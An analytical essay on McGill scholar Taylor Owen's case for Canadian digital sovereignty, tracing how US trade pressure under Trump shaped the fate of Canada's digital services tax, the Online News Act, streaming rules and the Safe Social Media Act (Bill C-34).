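# Taylor Owen on Canadian digital sovereignty and US technology power under Trump

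## Who Taylor Owen is and what Canada and the United States are disputing

Taylor Owen is a Canadian scholar of media and technology policy at McGill University in Montreal. He studies how artificial intelligence and digital platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X affect democracy. Since early 2025 he has argued that Canada's failure to regulate American technology companies now threatens the country's sovereignty. Over the same period, the Trump administration has pressed Canada, mainly through tariffs and trade talks, to drop or weaken several laws that bind those companies, and the Canadian government has given way on some of them.

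### Owen's posts and advisory roles

Owen joined McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy in January 2019 as Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications, according to the McGill Reporter's *In conversation with Taylor Owen, digital media scholar*. He had taught at the University of British Columbia and directed research at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Taylor Owen* page also lists his 2015 book, *Disruptive Power: The Crisis of the State in the Digital Age*, so he was interested in how digital technology affects governments well before the current dispute.

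He founded that Centre, a research group at McGill, in 2020. In 2026 it merged with the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a sister group led by Aengus Bridgman that studies misinformation and how news and opinion circulate in Canada. Anna Jahn is the merged Centre's executive director, according to Newsjunkie's *Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy*. Its researchers publish under their own names, so their findings are not necessarily Owen's views. He also hosts *Machines Like Us*, a Globe and Mail podcast that began in May 2024, in which he interviews people shaping AI.

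Owen is more than a commentator because he has also advised the federal government. In 2022 the culture department, Canadian Heritage, put him on an expert group that held nine workshops on how to regulate harmful content online. According to the Government of Canada (2026), the group's advice led to the Online Harms Act, the Trudeau government's bill to make platforms reduce such content. The government called the group back in March 2026 with eleven members, including Owen, and a brief that included AI chatbots and companions. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that he agreed the next bill should cover chatbots. The Carney government tabled that bill, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, and within days Owen explained it on CBC and in the Globe and Mail.

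He has a similar double position on AI. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* page lists 28 members, appointed in September 2025 for what the government called a 30-day national sprint. Owen is one of four members whose theme was safe AI systems and public trust; another is Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Owen later sent the minister his own report. Since June 2025 he has also advised Gander, a Canadian social media app that competes with the platforms he criticises.

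Owen therefore judges online safety and AI policy as someone who helped advise the government on both. He knows the subjects well, but he also has some stake in how the policies turn out. The government did not necessarily do what he wanted, since both panels could only advise and he was one member of each.

### The argument

Owen and Helen A. Hayes set out their argument in a Globe and Mail opinion piece on April 7, 2025, three weeks before a federal election. According to McGill University's summary, they argue that Canada's failure to regulate its digital space has become a national security concern, not just a matter of technology policy, because of rising disinformation and direct interference from the United States. They propose unified regulation instead of the scattered bills of the Trudeau years.

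They add that Canadians now see the United States as a greater foreign threat than China or Russia. This gives their argument less support than it seems to, because it reflects how Canadians feel about their neighbour, which in the spring of 2025 had a great deal to do with tariffs and talk of annexation. It doesn't measure online interference. Owen made a more concrete point the week before, when he said that X used to give researchers access to its data but now charges about $40,000 a month for its most detailed level of access, which effectively shuts Canadian researchers out. If he is right, a foreign company's price change left Canada unable to see properly what was happening on a platform that carried part of the election campaign.

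### What "digital sovereignty" means

Digital sovereignty is, broadly, a country's capacity to make and enforce its own decisions about the digital systems it uses. Governments disagree about how much of that technology must be domestically owned for a country to have this capacity. The Canadian and European definitions, for example, differ on this point.

The Canadian government defines digital sovereignty as its ability to exercise autonomy over its digital assets and services "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported", according to Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister in charge of federal computer systems. The idea comes from an October 2025 Treasury Board white paper. In *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty*, Osman (2025) reported the paper's reasoning that total autonomy is impossible in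 an interconnected world, because the government would have to build everything itself or buy only from suppliers entirely under Canadian jurisdiction, and even a Canadian supplier can be subject to foreign law.

The Council of the European Union's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) defines digital sovereignty as the ability of individuals, businesses and institutions to act independently in the digital world "without undue reliance on external actors". All EU member states signed the declaration, but it is not legally binding, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025). Under the declaration, sovereignty does not mean isolation or protectionism.

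Suppose a ministry keeps its files on an American company's servers. It can still be sovereign under the Canadian definition if it controls the decisions about those files. The European definition counts the reliance against it, and the question becomes whether the reliance is "undue", a term open to wide interpretation. The Canadian Shield Institute's *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two definitions and judges the European ambition much loftier. The headline wording supports that judgment, but the details narrow the contrast. Shared Services Canada divides its definition into control of data, operations and technology, and under technology it warns against being "overly dependent on monopolistic or foreign controlled vendors".

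Ottawa has also used a stricter test for public AI funding. In late November 2026 it said that a "sovereign" provider of AI computing power must be incorporated in Canada, have ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority, and keep its equipment and data in the country. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Michael Geist (2026) argues that even this test does not do enough to secure control of data. Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, is one of the best-known critics of the laws that Washington dislikes.

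The definitions also differ in scope, which matters more for Owen's argument. The Canadian definition is about the government's own computer systems. It doesn't cover what Facebook shows a voter, or whether Parliament can make Facebook change it. The European declaration is broader and includes the ability of member states to regulate digital infrastructure, data and technologies. Natasha Tusikov, a social scientist at York University, also includes regulation. She wrote in Policy Options after the 2025 election that the capacity to enact and enforce domestic laws is "core to autonomy". Owen's complaint about weak regulation fits this broader view, since a country that owned every server on its soil could still fall short of his standard if it regulated weakly.

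Jacob Helberg (2026) presents the American government's view of digital sovereignty in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, writing as US under secretary of state for economic affairs. He calls it a seductive idea that leads countries to rebuild at home an AI industry that already exists elsewhere, and so to stay behind. This argument against duplication has some force, especially for a country of Canada's size. It does not apply to the power to tax a company or set safety rules for it, because neither requires a country to duplicate the industry.

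### What the Trudeau government tried to do

Between 2022 and 2024 Justin Trudeau's government put most of its digital program before Parliament. Five measures matter here.

| Measure | Purpose | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax (2024) | Tax large companies 3% on Canadian revenue from certain online services | Ottawa dropped it in June 2025 and completed the repeal in March 2026 |
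| Online News Act (2023) | Make the largest platforms pay news publishers whose work they carry | In force, but its future is in doubt; Google pays $100 million a year, Meta blocks news |
| Online Streaming Act (2023) | Bring streaming services under Canadian content rules and have them help fund Canadian programs | In force, but Ottawa is undoing the payment rules |
| Online Harms Act (Bill C-63) | Make platforms reduce harmful content | Died in January 2025; the Safe Social Media Act of June 2026 takes up the subject |
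| AI and privacy bill (Bill C-27) | Modernise privacy law for business and create Canada's first AI law | Died in January 2025 |

The last two died when Trudeau prorogued Parliament on January 6, 2025, as he announced his resignation. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament without calling an election, and the governor general does it on the prime minister's advice. Government bills that have not passed die on the Order Paper, the list of business before the House, and a later government that wants them must normally reintroduce them from the start. The unfinished bills that died included one on cybersecurity, but prorogation did not affect the three measures that were already law.

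The two bills died two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so pressure from his second administration cannot have killed them. The online harms bill had been in Parliament for more than ten months by then. Owen and Hayes cite the abandoned bills as evidence of Canada's own failure to act.

The government's position on the Online Streaming Act is less clear. In 2024 the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), ordered streaming services to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenues, and the order went to court. In 2026 the CRTC announced a broader requirement of 15%, which included the original 5%. The government almost immediately said it would issue a new direction to undo the decision, and promised the industry $600 million in public money. It cited the cost to consumers, according to Global News' *Ottawa orders CRTC review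 of streamer spending rules, citing consumer cost*. In July it told the Federal Court of Appeal that it wanted to eliminate the base contributions. In November the culture minister, Marc Miller, still insisted that the streamers would eventually pay their share but would not say when, as Van Dyk (2026) reported in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*.

Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the streaming and news laws failed in foreseeable ways, and that taxpayers are now paying what Ottawa had meant American companies to pay. If he is right, Ottawa would have made some of these retreats even without pressure from Washington, though Washington did apply pressure.

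### How a Canadian law becomes a trade matter

The dispute begins with a list of significant foreign barriers to American exports, which a 1974 statute requires the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to publish every year. USTR, which handles trade policy for the president, invites public comments before each edition (USTR, 2025), so a company that dislikes a foreign law can ask to have it included. Being listed carries no penalty, but it turns one company's grievance into an official American one that the United States can raise in the next negotiation.

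The 2025 edition named three of the five Canadian measures. *Online News Act, Online Streaming Act, Digital Services Tax Listed as US Trade Barriers*, a Freezenet blog post, reproduces the passages. USTR wrote only that it "continues to monitor this issue" on the news law. It said the streaming rules might in effect exempt Canadian services while making American ones pay into funds they could not draw from. It objected most strongly to the tax, saying that Canada had singled out American firms and made the tax retroactive to January 2022, and that it should withdraw or repeal the measure.

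All three complaints allege discrimination. The trade treaty between the two countries and Mexico, which Canadians call CUSMA and Americans USMCA, requires Canada to treat American businesses no less favourably than its own. Canada's tax applied to any group, regardless of nationality, with global revenue of at least €750 million and more than $20 million in Canadian digital revenue. But most companies that meet such thresholds are American, and it is an open legal question whether a neutral rule breaks the treaty if it mainly affects American companies. The streaming complaint looks stronger, to the extent that it is accurate, because making companies pay into a fund they cannot use treats them differently as well as affecting them differently.

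In August 2024 the Biden administration used the treaty's dispute procedure to request formal consultations over the tax (USTR, *United States Requests USMCA Dispute Settlement Consultations on Canada’s Digital Services Tax*, 2024). If the talks did not settle the dispute within 75 days, the United States could ask for a panel to examine it. Canada gave up the tax before any panel had ruled.

Tariffs work differently because nobody has to show that the law breaks a treaty. Early in 2025 Trump threatened tariffs of 25% on Canadian goods in general and 10% on energy, then extended the threat to steel and aluminium. With tariffs like these, keeping a law on streaming or news can harm a steelworker in Hamilton who has no connection with either. Suspending trade talks has a similar effect, because it gives every exporter waiting for relief a reason to want the law repealed. In February 2025 Geist,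 in *Why the Trump Trade Threats Will Place Canadian Digital, Cultural, and AI*, predicted that a continuing trade fight would increase the pressure to scale back Canada's digital payments. Canada dropped the tax that June, after Trump had broken off talks over it. When USTR (2026) released the next edition of the list, its head, Jamieson Greer, openly credited the president with opening foreign markets by "using tariffs and brokering deals".

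The objections are older. American officials had been raising the tax with Canada since 2019 and sent three formal comments against it between 2021 and 2023. By late 2022, Geist (2022) noted, they were also complaining about the streaming and news bills, neither of which had yet passed. The Biden administration partly softened its position in 2024, when its list left out the Online News Act and acknowledged that governments have a "sovereign right" to regulate for legitimate public ends. The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the change, but it was reversed in 2025.

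So Trump inherited most of the complaints and changed the consequences of ignoring them. This weakens any suggestion in Owen's argument that the conflict began with one hostile president, but it also helps his argument, because it means Canada can't expect the conflict to end when Trump leaves. The 2026 list, which came out after Ottawa had given up the tax, still named the Online News Act and the Online Streaming Act.

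## The digital services tax and the Online News Act

Parliament had passed both laws before Trump returned to office, so they show what happens to a Canadian technology law when Washington and the companies push back. Canada gave up the digital services tax over a weekend. The Online News Act is still in force, but Meta has avoided paying under it since 2023 and, by some accounts, came close to getting a formal exemption in August 2026.

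### The tax and its repeal

The tax took 3% of a large company's Canadian revenue from online advertising, social media, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. The first C$20 million a year was exempt, so a company with C$1 billion of covered revenue would owe 3% of C$980 million, or C$29.4 million a year.

That is a modest sum for a company of that size, but the first bill was much larger because the tax was backdated. Parliament passed the tax in June 2024 and applied it to revenue from January 2022 onward, so the first payment, due on June 30, 2025, covered three years. If the company in the example had earned the same amount each year, it would have owed $88.2 million at once.

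On Friday, June 27, Trump broke off all trade talks with Canada over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff within a week. On Sunday night, Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne announced that Canada would cancel the payments due Monday and rescind the law. Talks resumed, but the two governments missed their July 21 target for a deal. Parliament completed the repeal in March 2026.

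Ottawa gave up a forecast $7.2 billion over five years. In *Canadian Government Caves on Digital Services Tax*, Geist points out that all it got in return was the restart of negotiations that the tax had interrupted.

### The open letter and Geist's criticism

On June 30, the day after the announcement, Owen and his Centre signed *Canada cannot afford to concede more to foreign tech giants*, an open letter to Carney and Champagne from OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open internet. The other signatories include the Canadian Medical Association, the union Unifor and Adrienne Clarkson, a former governor general.

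The signatories demanded that Ottawa find another way to use foreign technology companies' untaxed profits to fund Canadian alternatives, and that it strengthen digital sovereignty in trade negotiations and in its own digital policy. They also demanded that it make no further concessions on the streaming and news laws or on future work on online harms, AI and privacy.

Their reasoning is partly economic. They say American technology companies made $20.7 billion in Canada in 2023 from distributing online content and have not paid their fair share of tax. They also say the companies are crushing domestic competitors and eroding the finances of the news media. By their account, the decision gives the companies an immediate $2.5 billion windfall and a $7.2 billion tax break over five years, though they don't make clear whether the first figure is part of the second.

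The rest of the signatories' argument is political. They are disturbed that the chief executives of Alphabet, Meta, Apple, Amazon and X have aligned themselves with an administration that threatens Canada's independence. An executive's friendliness with a president is weak evidence of how a company will behave in Canada. The signatories' worry about further concessions has proved better founded, since the US government kept pressing Canada over its streaming and news laws after the tax was gone.

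Owen endorsed those demands by signing the letter. But it was a joint letter about what Canada should do next, so his signature is little evidence of whether he would have set the rate at 3% or backdated the tax.

Geist thinks the government handled the tax badly throughout. Canada pressed on despite years of American warnings, while other countries were seeking an international agreement, and it alone rejected a longer moratorium on new digital services taxes. Backdating the tax hardened the opposition. Businesses asked for a delay so that Ottawa could bargain over the tax as part of a wider trade deal, but ministers ignored them.

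He also notes that companies had begun passing the cost on to Canadian businesses. In October 2024, Google added a 2.5% surcharge to advertisements shown in Canada. Since the tax was 3%, the surcharge moved most of the burden from Google to the Canadian shops and charities that buy its ads. This weakens the letter's claim that the tax made technology companies pay their share.

Both sides cite Britain. The signatories say it got a trade deal with Washington without conceding anything on its digital services tax. Geist agrees that Britain kept its tax, but adds that the rate was lower, at 2%, and that the wider agreement included commitments on digital trade. So a country could keep such a tax under Trump, though Britain had more to offer alongside it.

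Geist mostly asks whether Ottawa designed and timed the tax well, while the letter's signatories ask whether Canada can keep a law its Parliament has passed when the United States objects. A sovereign country can pass a bad tax, so flaws in this one don't settle their question. If American retaliation was as predictable as Geist says, that supports the signatories' case, because it means the limit on Parliament is ongoing.

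Geist comes closer to the letter's question when he calls the cancellation understandable, given how much Canada needs a trade deal, and lists privacy, data sovereignty and competition as worth protecting. He implies that Canada should save its limited bargaining power for laws that matter more. That is sensible, but it takes for granted the weak position that the letter is about.

### How the Online News Act works

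In his Globe and Mail column that same week, *Canada's DST Debacle a Case Study of Digital Strategy Trouble*, Geist described a pattern in which ministers talk tough, practically dare the companies to react, then look frantically for a way out. The Online News Act is one of his main examples.

*The Implications of Canada's Online News Act* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview in which Owen explained the law just after it passed. Google and Facebook had taken much of the advertising money that once paid for journalism. They already had deals with some Canadian publishers, but the terms were secret and a small local paper had no power to get one. Under the Act, a publisher or a group of publishers can ask a platform to negotiate. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to an arbitrator under the CRTC.

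A platform can avoid that process by making enough deals of its own. The money must go to journalism and reach outlets of different kinds and sizes across the country. To qualify, an outlet needs only two full-time journalists, one of whom may be the owner, and basic editorial standards.

Owen wanted the deals between platforms and publishers under the Online News Act to be fully public. Instead, platforms report them to the regulator, which publishes only general totals. He said that publishers and platforms both fought full disclosure, and that full disclosure seemed likely to breach the trade agreement with the United States. If he was right, the agreement had limited the Act before it passed.

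### Why Meta left and Google stayed

The Act applies to platforms that carry news, so a company can avoid it by carrying none. Meta did this in the summer of 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

Owen had predicted that Meta would block news. In his view, the company was already moving away from news around the world and could block a list of web addresses fairly easily. He thought the threat was really aimed at lawmakers in California, the US Senate, Britain and Brazil, who were considering similar bills. Blocking news was harder for Google, because removing every news site from a search index is technically difficult and a search engine that promises the best answer to any question can't easily leave out all of journalism. Owen suggested that Google set up a transparent fund open to all publishers, and the eventual arrangement was similar. Google pays $100 million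 a year in return for an exemption from the Act, and the Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent body, distributes the money.

Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that Google actively scans news sites for content, while Meta doesn't seek news out. She said publishers post it themselves because they want the readers (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*).

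Owen called his reaction to the law "mixed". His largest worry was that a federal tax credit already covered about a quarter of journalists' labour costs, and payments from technology companies might cover another quarter. He didn't think it desirable for a free press to rely on government and technology companies for half of those costs in the long term. He saw such laws as temporary help for an industry in transition, and advised American legislators to give theirs an end date.

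He was much firmer about what should happen after Meta's threat. Parliament had passed the law, and he asked what it would show about Canadian democracy if the government then gave in to American companies. He added that Facebook, not the government, was "turning off the news".

The core of Owen's sovereignty argument was in place two years before the tariffs, with companies as the opponent instead of the White House. He meant it to hold whether or not people liked the law. But it can't require Canada to keep every law a foreign company dislikes, because a democratic parliament can also decide that it made a mistake. The reason for changing a law matters, and outsiders often can't tell whether a government reconsidered the law or gave in to pressure.

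### What the block did

A year into the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, then still a separate group from Owen's centre, tried to measure the effects. It tracked Canadian outlets' social media accounts, compared engagement (likes, comments, shares and so on) before and after the block, and surveyed the public. GZERO Media's *Meta’s news ban in Canada has led to a media disaster* gives the main results:

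- Outlets lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.
- They lost nearly half of their engagement across all platforms, and gains elsewhere did not make up for it.
- Nearly a third of the local outlets that had been active on social media had gone dormant there.
- About three-quarters of the public did not know about the block.

The same August 2024 Observatory study is the source of the widely quoted estimate that Canadians lost 11 million news views a day on the two platforms.

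The 85% figure is the most solid, since it describes the platforms where Meta imposed the block. The fall across all platforms is harder to attribute entirely to Meta, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of other changes that year. An outlet that is dormant on social media may still be publishing on its own site. GZERO Media also wrote that Canadians were consuming more disinformation than ever, but none of these numbers measures disinformation.

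The losses support Meta's case, because publishers who lose this much when a platform leaves must have been getting something valuable from it for free. They also support Owen's opposing case, because they show that publishers needed Meta far more than Meta needed them, which is the imbalance the law was meant to correct. Parliament had no way to make Meta stay under the rules it wrote, and publishers bore much of the harm when Meta left.

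### The Act enters the trade talks

In December 2025 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, named the news and streaming laws as concerns ahead of the 2026 review of CUSMA. On January 16, 2026, a spokesperson for Marc Miller, the culture minister, said the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing the news law or its regulations. Osman and Patriquin reported that statement, but also cited two unnamed sources who said officials were already talking to Meta about changes that could bring news back. Less than two weeks later, Miller's office confirmed that discussions were under way and called them "nothing new", according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM (2026).

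The denial and the talks can be reconciled. The Act allows exemptions, so Ottawa could grant Meta one without asking Parliament to amend the law.

Supporters of repeal had several arguments by then. Meta said the law misrepresented who benefits when a publisher posts a link. Geist thought the law had failed by its own standards, since it brought in Google's money but led Meta to block news. Even MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on a blog that strongly supports the law, concedes that it was "born middle-aged" because it rests on links to news stories, which Google is replacing with AI-written answers. But Angus Frame, president of the newspaper company Torstar, told Osman and Patriquin that Google's $100 million would likely vanish if the government changed the law significantly. Outright repeal would therefore likely cost publishers that money,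 even though it might put their news back on Facebook.

On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend CUSMA to 2042 and chose annual reviews instead (Bergeron, 2026, *LeBlanc says Canada seeking clarity after U.S. opts for annual CUSMA review*). The treaty remains in force, but each review gives Washington a new chance to raise Canadian laws it dislikes.

Talks reached a critical point in August under the threat of a 50% tariff. On August 18, Greer wrote that the coming deal would include "digital trade alignment". In *They Already Had Almost Everything*, the trade lawyer Barry Appleton (2026) says that Canada had never used the phrase and that nobody explained it. Two days later, the Toronto Star columnist Justin Ling reported that the Online News Act was a likely concession and that publishers had been told to prepare for its end. Paul Deegan, who heads the publishers' lobby group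 News Media Canada, told MediaPolicy.ca that he knew of no such warning (*The public got there first. Carney got there later*, 2026). Ling's report still caused an uproar in Quebec, where the Bloc Québécois spoke of capitulation.

Carney suspended the talks late on August 21. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade negotiations* (2026), he blamed last-minute American changes that he called "unfair, uneconomic" and promised to match the tariff, which fell on roughly $28 billion of Canadian goods. He later said that Trump's team had wanted to restrict Canada's trade deals with other countries, endanger its protections for language and culture, and keep heavy tariffs on some cars. Greer replied that this went far beyond anything the two sides had discussed, according to the Brandon Sun's *LeBlanc fields questions about trade negotiations with Trump administration* (2026).

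The best evidence on the cultural demands is the on-the-record account of Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator. She said that on the final night the Americans were still asking Canada to drop its rules on giving Canadian programs prominence on streaming services. Appleton notes that Ottawa had been willing to give way on the streamers' payments but not on prominence. He also thinks Canada's ambassador is right that no single issue killed the deal, and that goods such as steel and cars mattered more.

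Ottawa may have come closer to making concessions on the Online News Act than on the streaming rules. In November Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Ottawa and Meta had nearly agreed on terms before the talks collapsed. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption from the Act. By Politico's account, the proposal was part of the wider trade negotiation.

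That account rests on one anonymous source, but Meta has said something similar openly. Curran told Politico in early November that the matter would "very likely" be settled through the trade talks (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Heer, a technology blogger in Calgary, suspects Curran was applying pressure, and she may well have been. Still, Meta's expectation that trade negotiators will settle its obligations under a Canadian law is good evidence for Owen's view. If Politico is right, the law survived August because the talks broke down over other issues, rather than because Ottawa defended it.

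Canada may have had more room to manoeuvre in June 2025 than its government thought. Polling during the final week found that about six in ten Canadian voters opposed further concessions, and MediaPolicy.ca argues that Carney had misread the country both then and when he dropped the tax. Collins (2026) reported in *Culture change* that the Bloc's leader, Yves-François Blanchet, was among those who urged him to bring the tax back after the collapse.

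### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The Online News Act remains in force, and Meta still blocks news in Canada. Google makes payments under a five-year deal that expires in 2029. Meta's block shuts out established Canadian outlets, while smaller ones post Canadian Press stories every day. The CRTC has not ruled on a complaint about how Meta applies the block. As of November 21, the wait for a ruling had reached 290 days, according to MediaPolicy.ca.

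Miller says the discussions with Meta are confidential. He has also said that the news and streaming laws "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped", in contrast to his office's defence of the news law in January. The House of Commons heritage committee has recommended that the government uphold both laws in trade negotiations. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an American industry group representing Google, Amazon and Apple wants the White House to press Canada to scrap them, along with policies that favour Canadian technology companies. Google evidently still opposes the news law despite its deal.

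On December 2, Unifor, which represents media workers, asked Miller to reject any exemption for Meta unless it pays fair compensation. In *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break* (2026), Unifor president Lana Payne argues that a deal worth less than Google's $100 million a year would be a step backwards for Canadian media and digital sovereignty. She also has a practical point, because if Meta gets its exemption for almost nothing, Google will have little reason to offer $100 million again in 2029.

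Trade talks are moving again, and Trump's administration has softened its tone towards Canada since his party lost the midterm elections in November. Greer has said the two sides are close to a deal, according to Global News' *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*. Carney expects any agreement to lift the 50% tariffs. Neither government has said whether the Online News Act is part of the deal.

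## Owen's proposal for one technology law, and the online safety bill that followed

The tax and the news law were mostly about money that American companies should pay in Canada, while the law Owen proposed in April 2025 was about how platforms and AI systems behave. The government has since tabled a bill that addresses some of the same issues. Owen supports its main design, but the bill as tabled lacks some protections he had asked for.

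### The Tech Accountability and Sovereignty Act

Owen and Hayes argue that weak digital regulation endangers national security, citing disinformation, American interference and polling on foreign threats. According to McGill University's *Taylor Owen and Helen A. Hayes on Protecting Canada’s Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they propose combining the key elements of the bills abandoned after prorogation, including those on online harms, AI and cybersecurity, in a single Tech Accountability and Sovereignty Act.

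The old bills are the best guide to what each part would do. Owen (2026) wrote in *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act* that the core of the Online Harms Act was sound. That bill defined the services it covered by what they do, and gave them duties to act responsibly and protect children. Companies would have had to assess the risks their services create, report on them publicly and answer to an independent regulator with roughly 330 staff. The AI bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The cybersecurity bill would have let the government order telecom companies to secure their networks, and required operators of vital systems such as banks and pipelines to report attacks.

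Putting all this in one law has a drawback, as the Online Harms Act shows. The government had combined its platform rules with changes to criminal and hate-speech law, and those changes drew most of the objections. It didn't split the two until December 2024, a month before the parliamentary session ended. By June 2026 Owen was advising Ottawa to reintroduce the platform rules with targeted amendments, a much narrower project than the one he and Hayes had proposed.

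### From platform harms to national security

"Interference" can mean two things. When Trump threatens a tariff to get rid of a Canadian law, his government is openly pressing Canada's, and no rule about platforms would prevent that. A foreign government, or a platform owner friendly to it, could also secretly change what Canadians see during an election. Such manipulation would clearly be a national security matter, and a platform law might expose it. The argument needs evidence that this has happened or could easily happen, which the polling can't provide.

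The remedy doesn't fit the premises very well either. The Online Harms Act covered seven kinds of content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images posted without consent and incitement to violence, but not disinformation. Reviving the bill might have been worthwhile for children and abuse victims, but it would have done little directly about the first problem Owen and Hayes name.

Access to information is a better link between the two. "A regulator can only govern what it can see," Owen wrote in June 2026. He wants platforms to give vetted, independent researchers access to their data, as they do under EU law, and to report routinely to the regulator on their safety decisions. Canada would then have a better chance of detecting a manipulated feed, which is difficult while X charges researchers so much for its data.

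So the premises support a narrower conclusion than the one Owen and Hayes draw. Canada is poorly equipped to detect a security threat that comes through platforms, but that doesn't show how serious the threat is. Their claim about sovereignty needs less proof. If Canadian authorities can't inspect or correct the services where many citizens get their news, Canada has already lost some control, even if nobody is abusing those services.

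### What Bill C-34 would do

Marc Miller, the culture minister, tabled the Safe Social Media Act on June 10, 2026. In *Canada Is Not Banning Teenagers from Social Media*, Matheson (2026) describes it as the Online Harms Act without its most controversial elements. Platforms would have to reduce exposure to defined categories of harmful content, curb addictive design features for children, label synthetic content, and quickly remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images posted without consent.

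The best-known part is the age limit. Platforms it covers would have to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, and therefore have to check users' ages. A platform could then submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. If the Commission approved it, the platform could let younger users back in and stop checking ages.

The Commission could audit companies and fine them up to 3% of their global revenue. The digital services tax was also 3%, but only of Canadian revenue. A company that earns C$1 billion in Canada and C$100 billion worldwide would have owed at most C$29.4 million a year under the tax, while the maximum fine would be C$3 billion, about a hundred times as much.

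The bill would also set specific duties for AI chatbots. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) mentions crisis intervention requirements and a ban on chatbots posing as humans. Owen had already recommended covering chatbots as a member of the AI task force. In *Four things* he cites the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where eight people were killed. OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's earlier conversations with ChatGPT. By Owen's account, some employees wanted to refer the case, but the company's leaders decided it did not meet their threshold, and no Canadian authority had standing to ask why.

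### What Owen asked for and what he got

Owen published *Four things* two days before Miller tabled the bill. In it, the government kept the framework he liked, created a standalone regulator, wrote separate duties for chatbots and made the age limit conditional. Owen had argued that an outright ban requires nothing of a platform, while a moratorium that lifts once the product is safe gives the company a reason to redesign it.

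Owen welcomed the bill within a day. According to McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Canada's Conditional Approach to Online Safety* (2026), he called the age limit "the stick" that would make platforms design for children's safety, and cited a poll in which 84% of the public supported a design-based approach. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, now part of his Centre, ran the poll. People can support safer design without wanting to prove their age, so the poll doesn't show whether they would accept the bill's age limit.

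The largest gap is in what a platform must do to earn its exemption. Owen wanted platforms to stop algorithms from pushing content into minors' accounts, turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for minors, and submit to independent audits. He was willing to let the regulator set the details. But Geist (2026) told MPs in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* that the bill has no criteria for an exemption. He counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by cabinet and 31 by the Commission.

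The Commission will also need people who can test companies' claims about their systems. Owen notes that Ofcom, the British regulator, hired around 350 people for online safety, some from senior jobs at Meta, Microsoft and Google. He doubts that Ottawa can do the same under normal federal pay rules and wants the new body to have its own hiring authority. After the bill came out, he told CBC Radio that the regulator's design still needed work, according to McGill University's *Taylor Owen on the Safe Social Media Act and AI Chatbots* (2026).

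C-34 partly achieves what Owen proposed in 2025. It covers online harms and one kind of AI product, but it isn't a general AI law or a cybersecurity law. The public case for legislation has also changed. Miller talks about children, and Owen's *Four things* doesn't mention national security, disinformation or the Trump administration. This change may help politically, because a child safety law is harder for Washington to attack than one with "sovereignty" in its title.

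### Whether Canada could enforce it

Owen argues that Canada can enforce such a law against American companies. In McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Enforcing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), a summary of his CBC News interview, he points to the size of the fines and to similar rules already in effect in Britain and the European Union. Because Canada's approach broadly matches theirs, he adds, the companies would have more to lose by defying the law and would be less likely to leave.

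The foreign examples are good evidence that companies will change their products when a law requires it. Australia may be the best example, because it got results despite having fewer people than Canada. Owen notes that its ban on under-16s led platforms to remove or restrict 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, although Reddit is challenging the law in court. It is less certain that this protects children. Geist says early evidence from Australia and Britain shows many children getting around the age checks.

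These precedents support the bill's general duties better than its exemption scheme. Owen calls C-34 "one of the first trials in the world" of using access restrictions to force platforms to comply. The restrictions work only if a platform wants users under 16 back enough to pay for a redesign. A company could instead keep them out permanently, or quietly benefit from those who get around the restrictions.

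Owen has a fairly strong case on withdrawal. Meta could block news and keep its Canadian users and advertisers, so it lost little by leaving the news business. C-34 would apply to the social media service itself, so a company would have to give up its Canadian market to escape the whole law.

Timing is a more immediate problem, because a fine of 3% is not much of a threat until there is a regulator to impose it. During the House debate that Geist (2026) covers in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, a Conservative MP said that, by the government's own estimate, the Commission will probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. CTV News reports in *Could PM Carney’s social media ban be derailed by Trump* that the age limit could take effect before then, and that nobody would verify or enforce compliance until the regulator exists.

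Owen's reasons all concern what the companies would do. They leave out Washington's response, which was decisive on the digital services tax. Ottawa cancelled that tax before the first payment fell due, so the companies never had to choose between paying and refusing. Canada might be able to enforce C-34 against Meta and still decide that the tariffs would cost too much.

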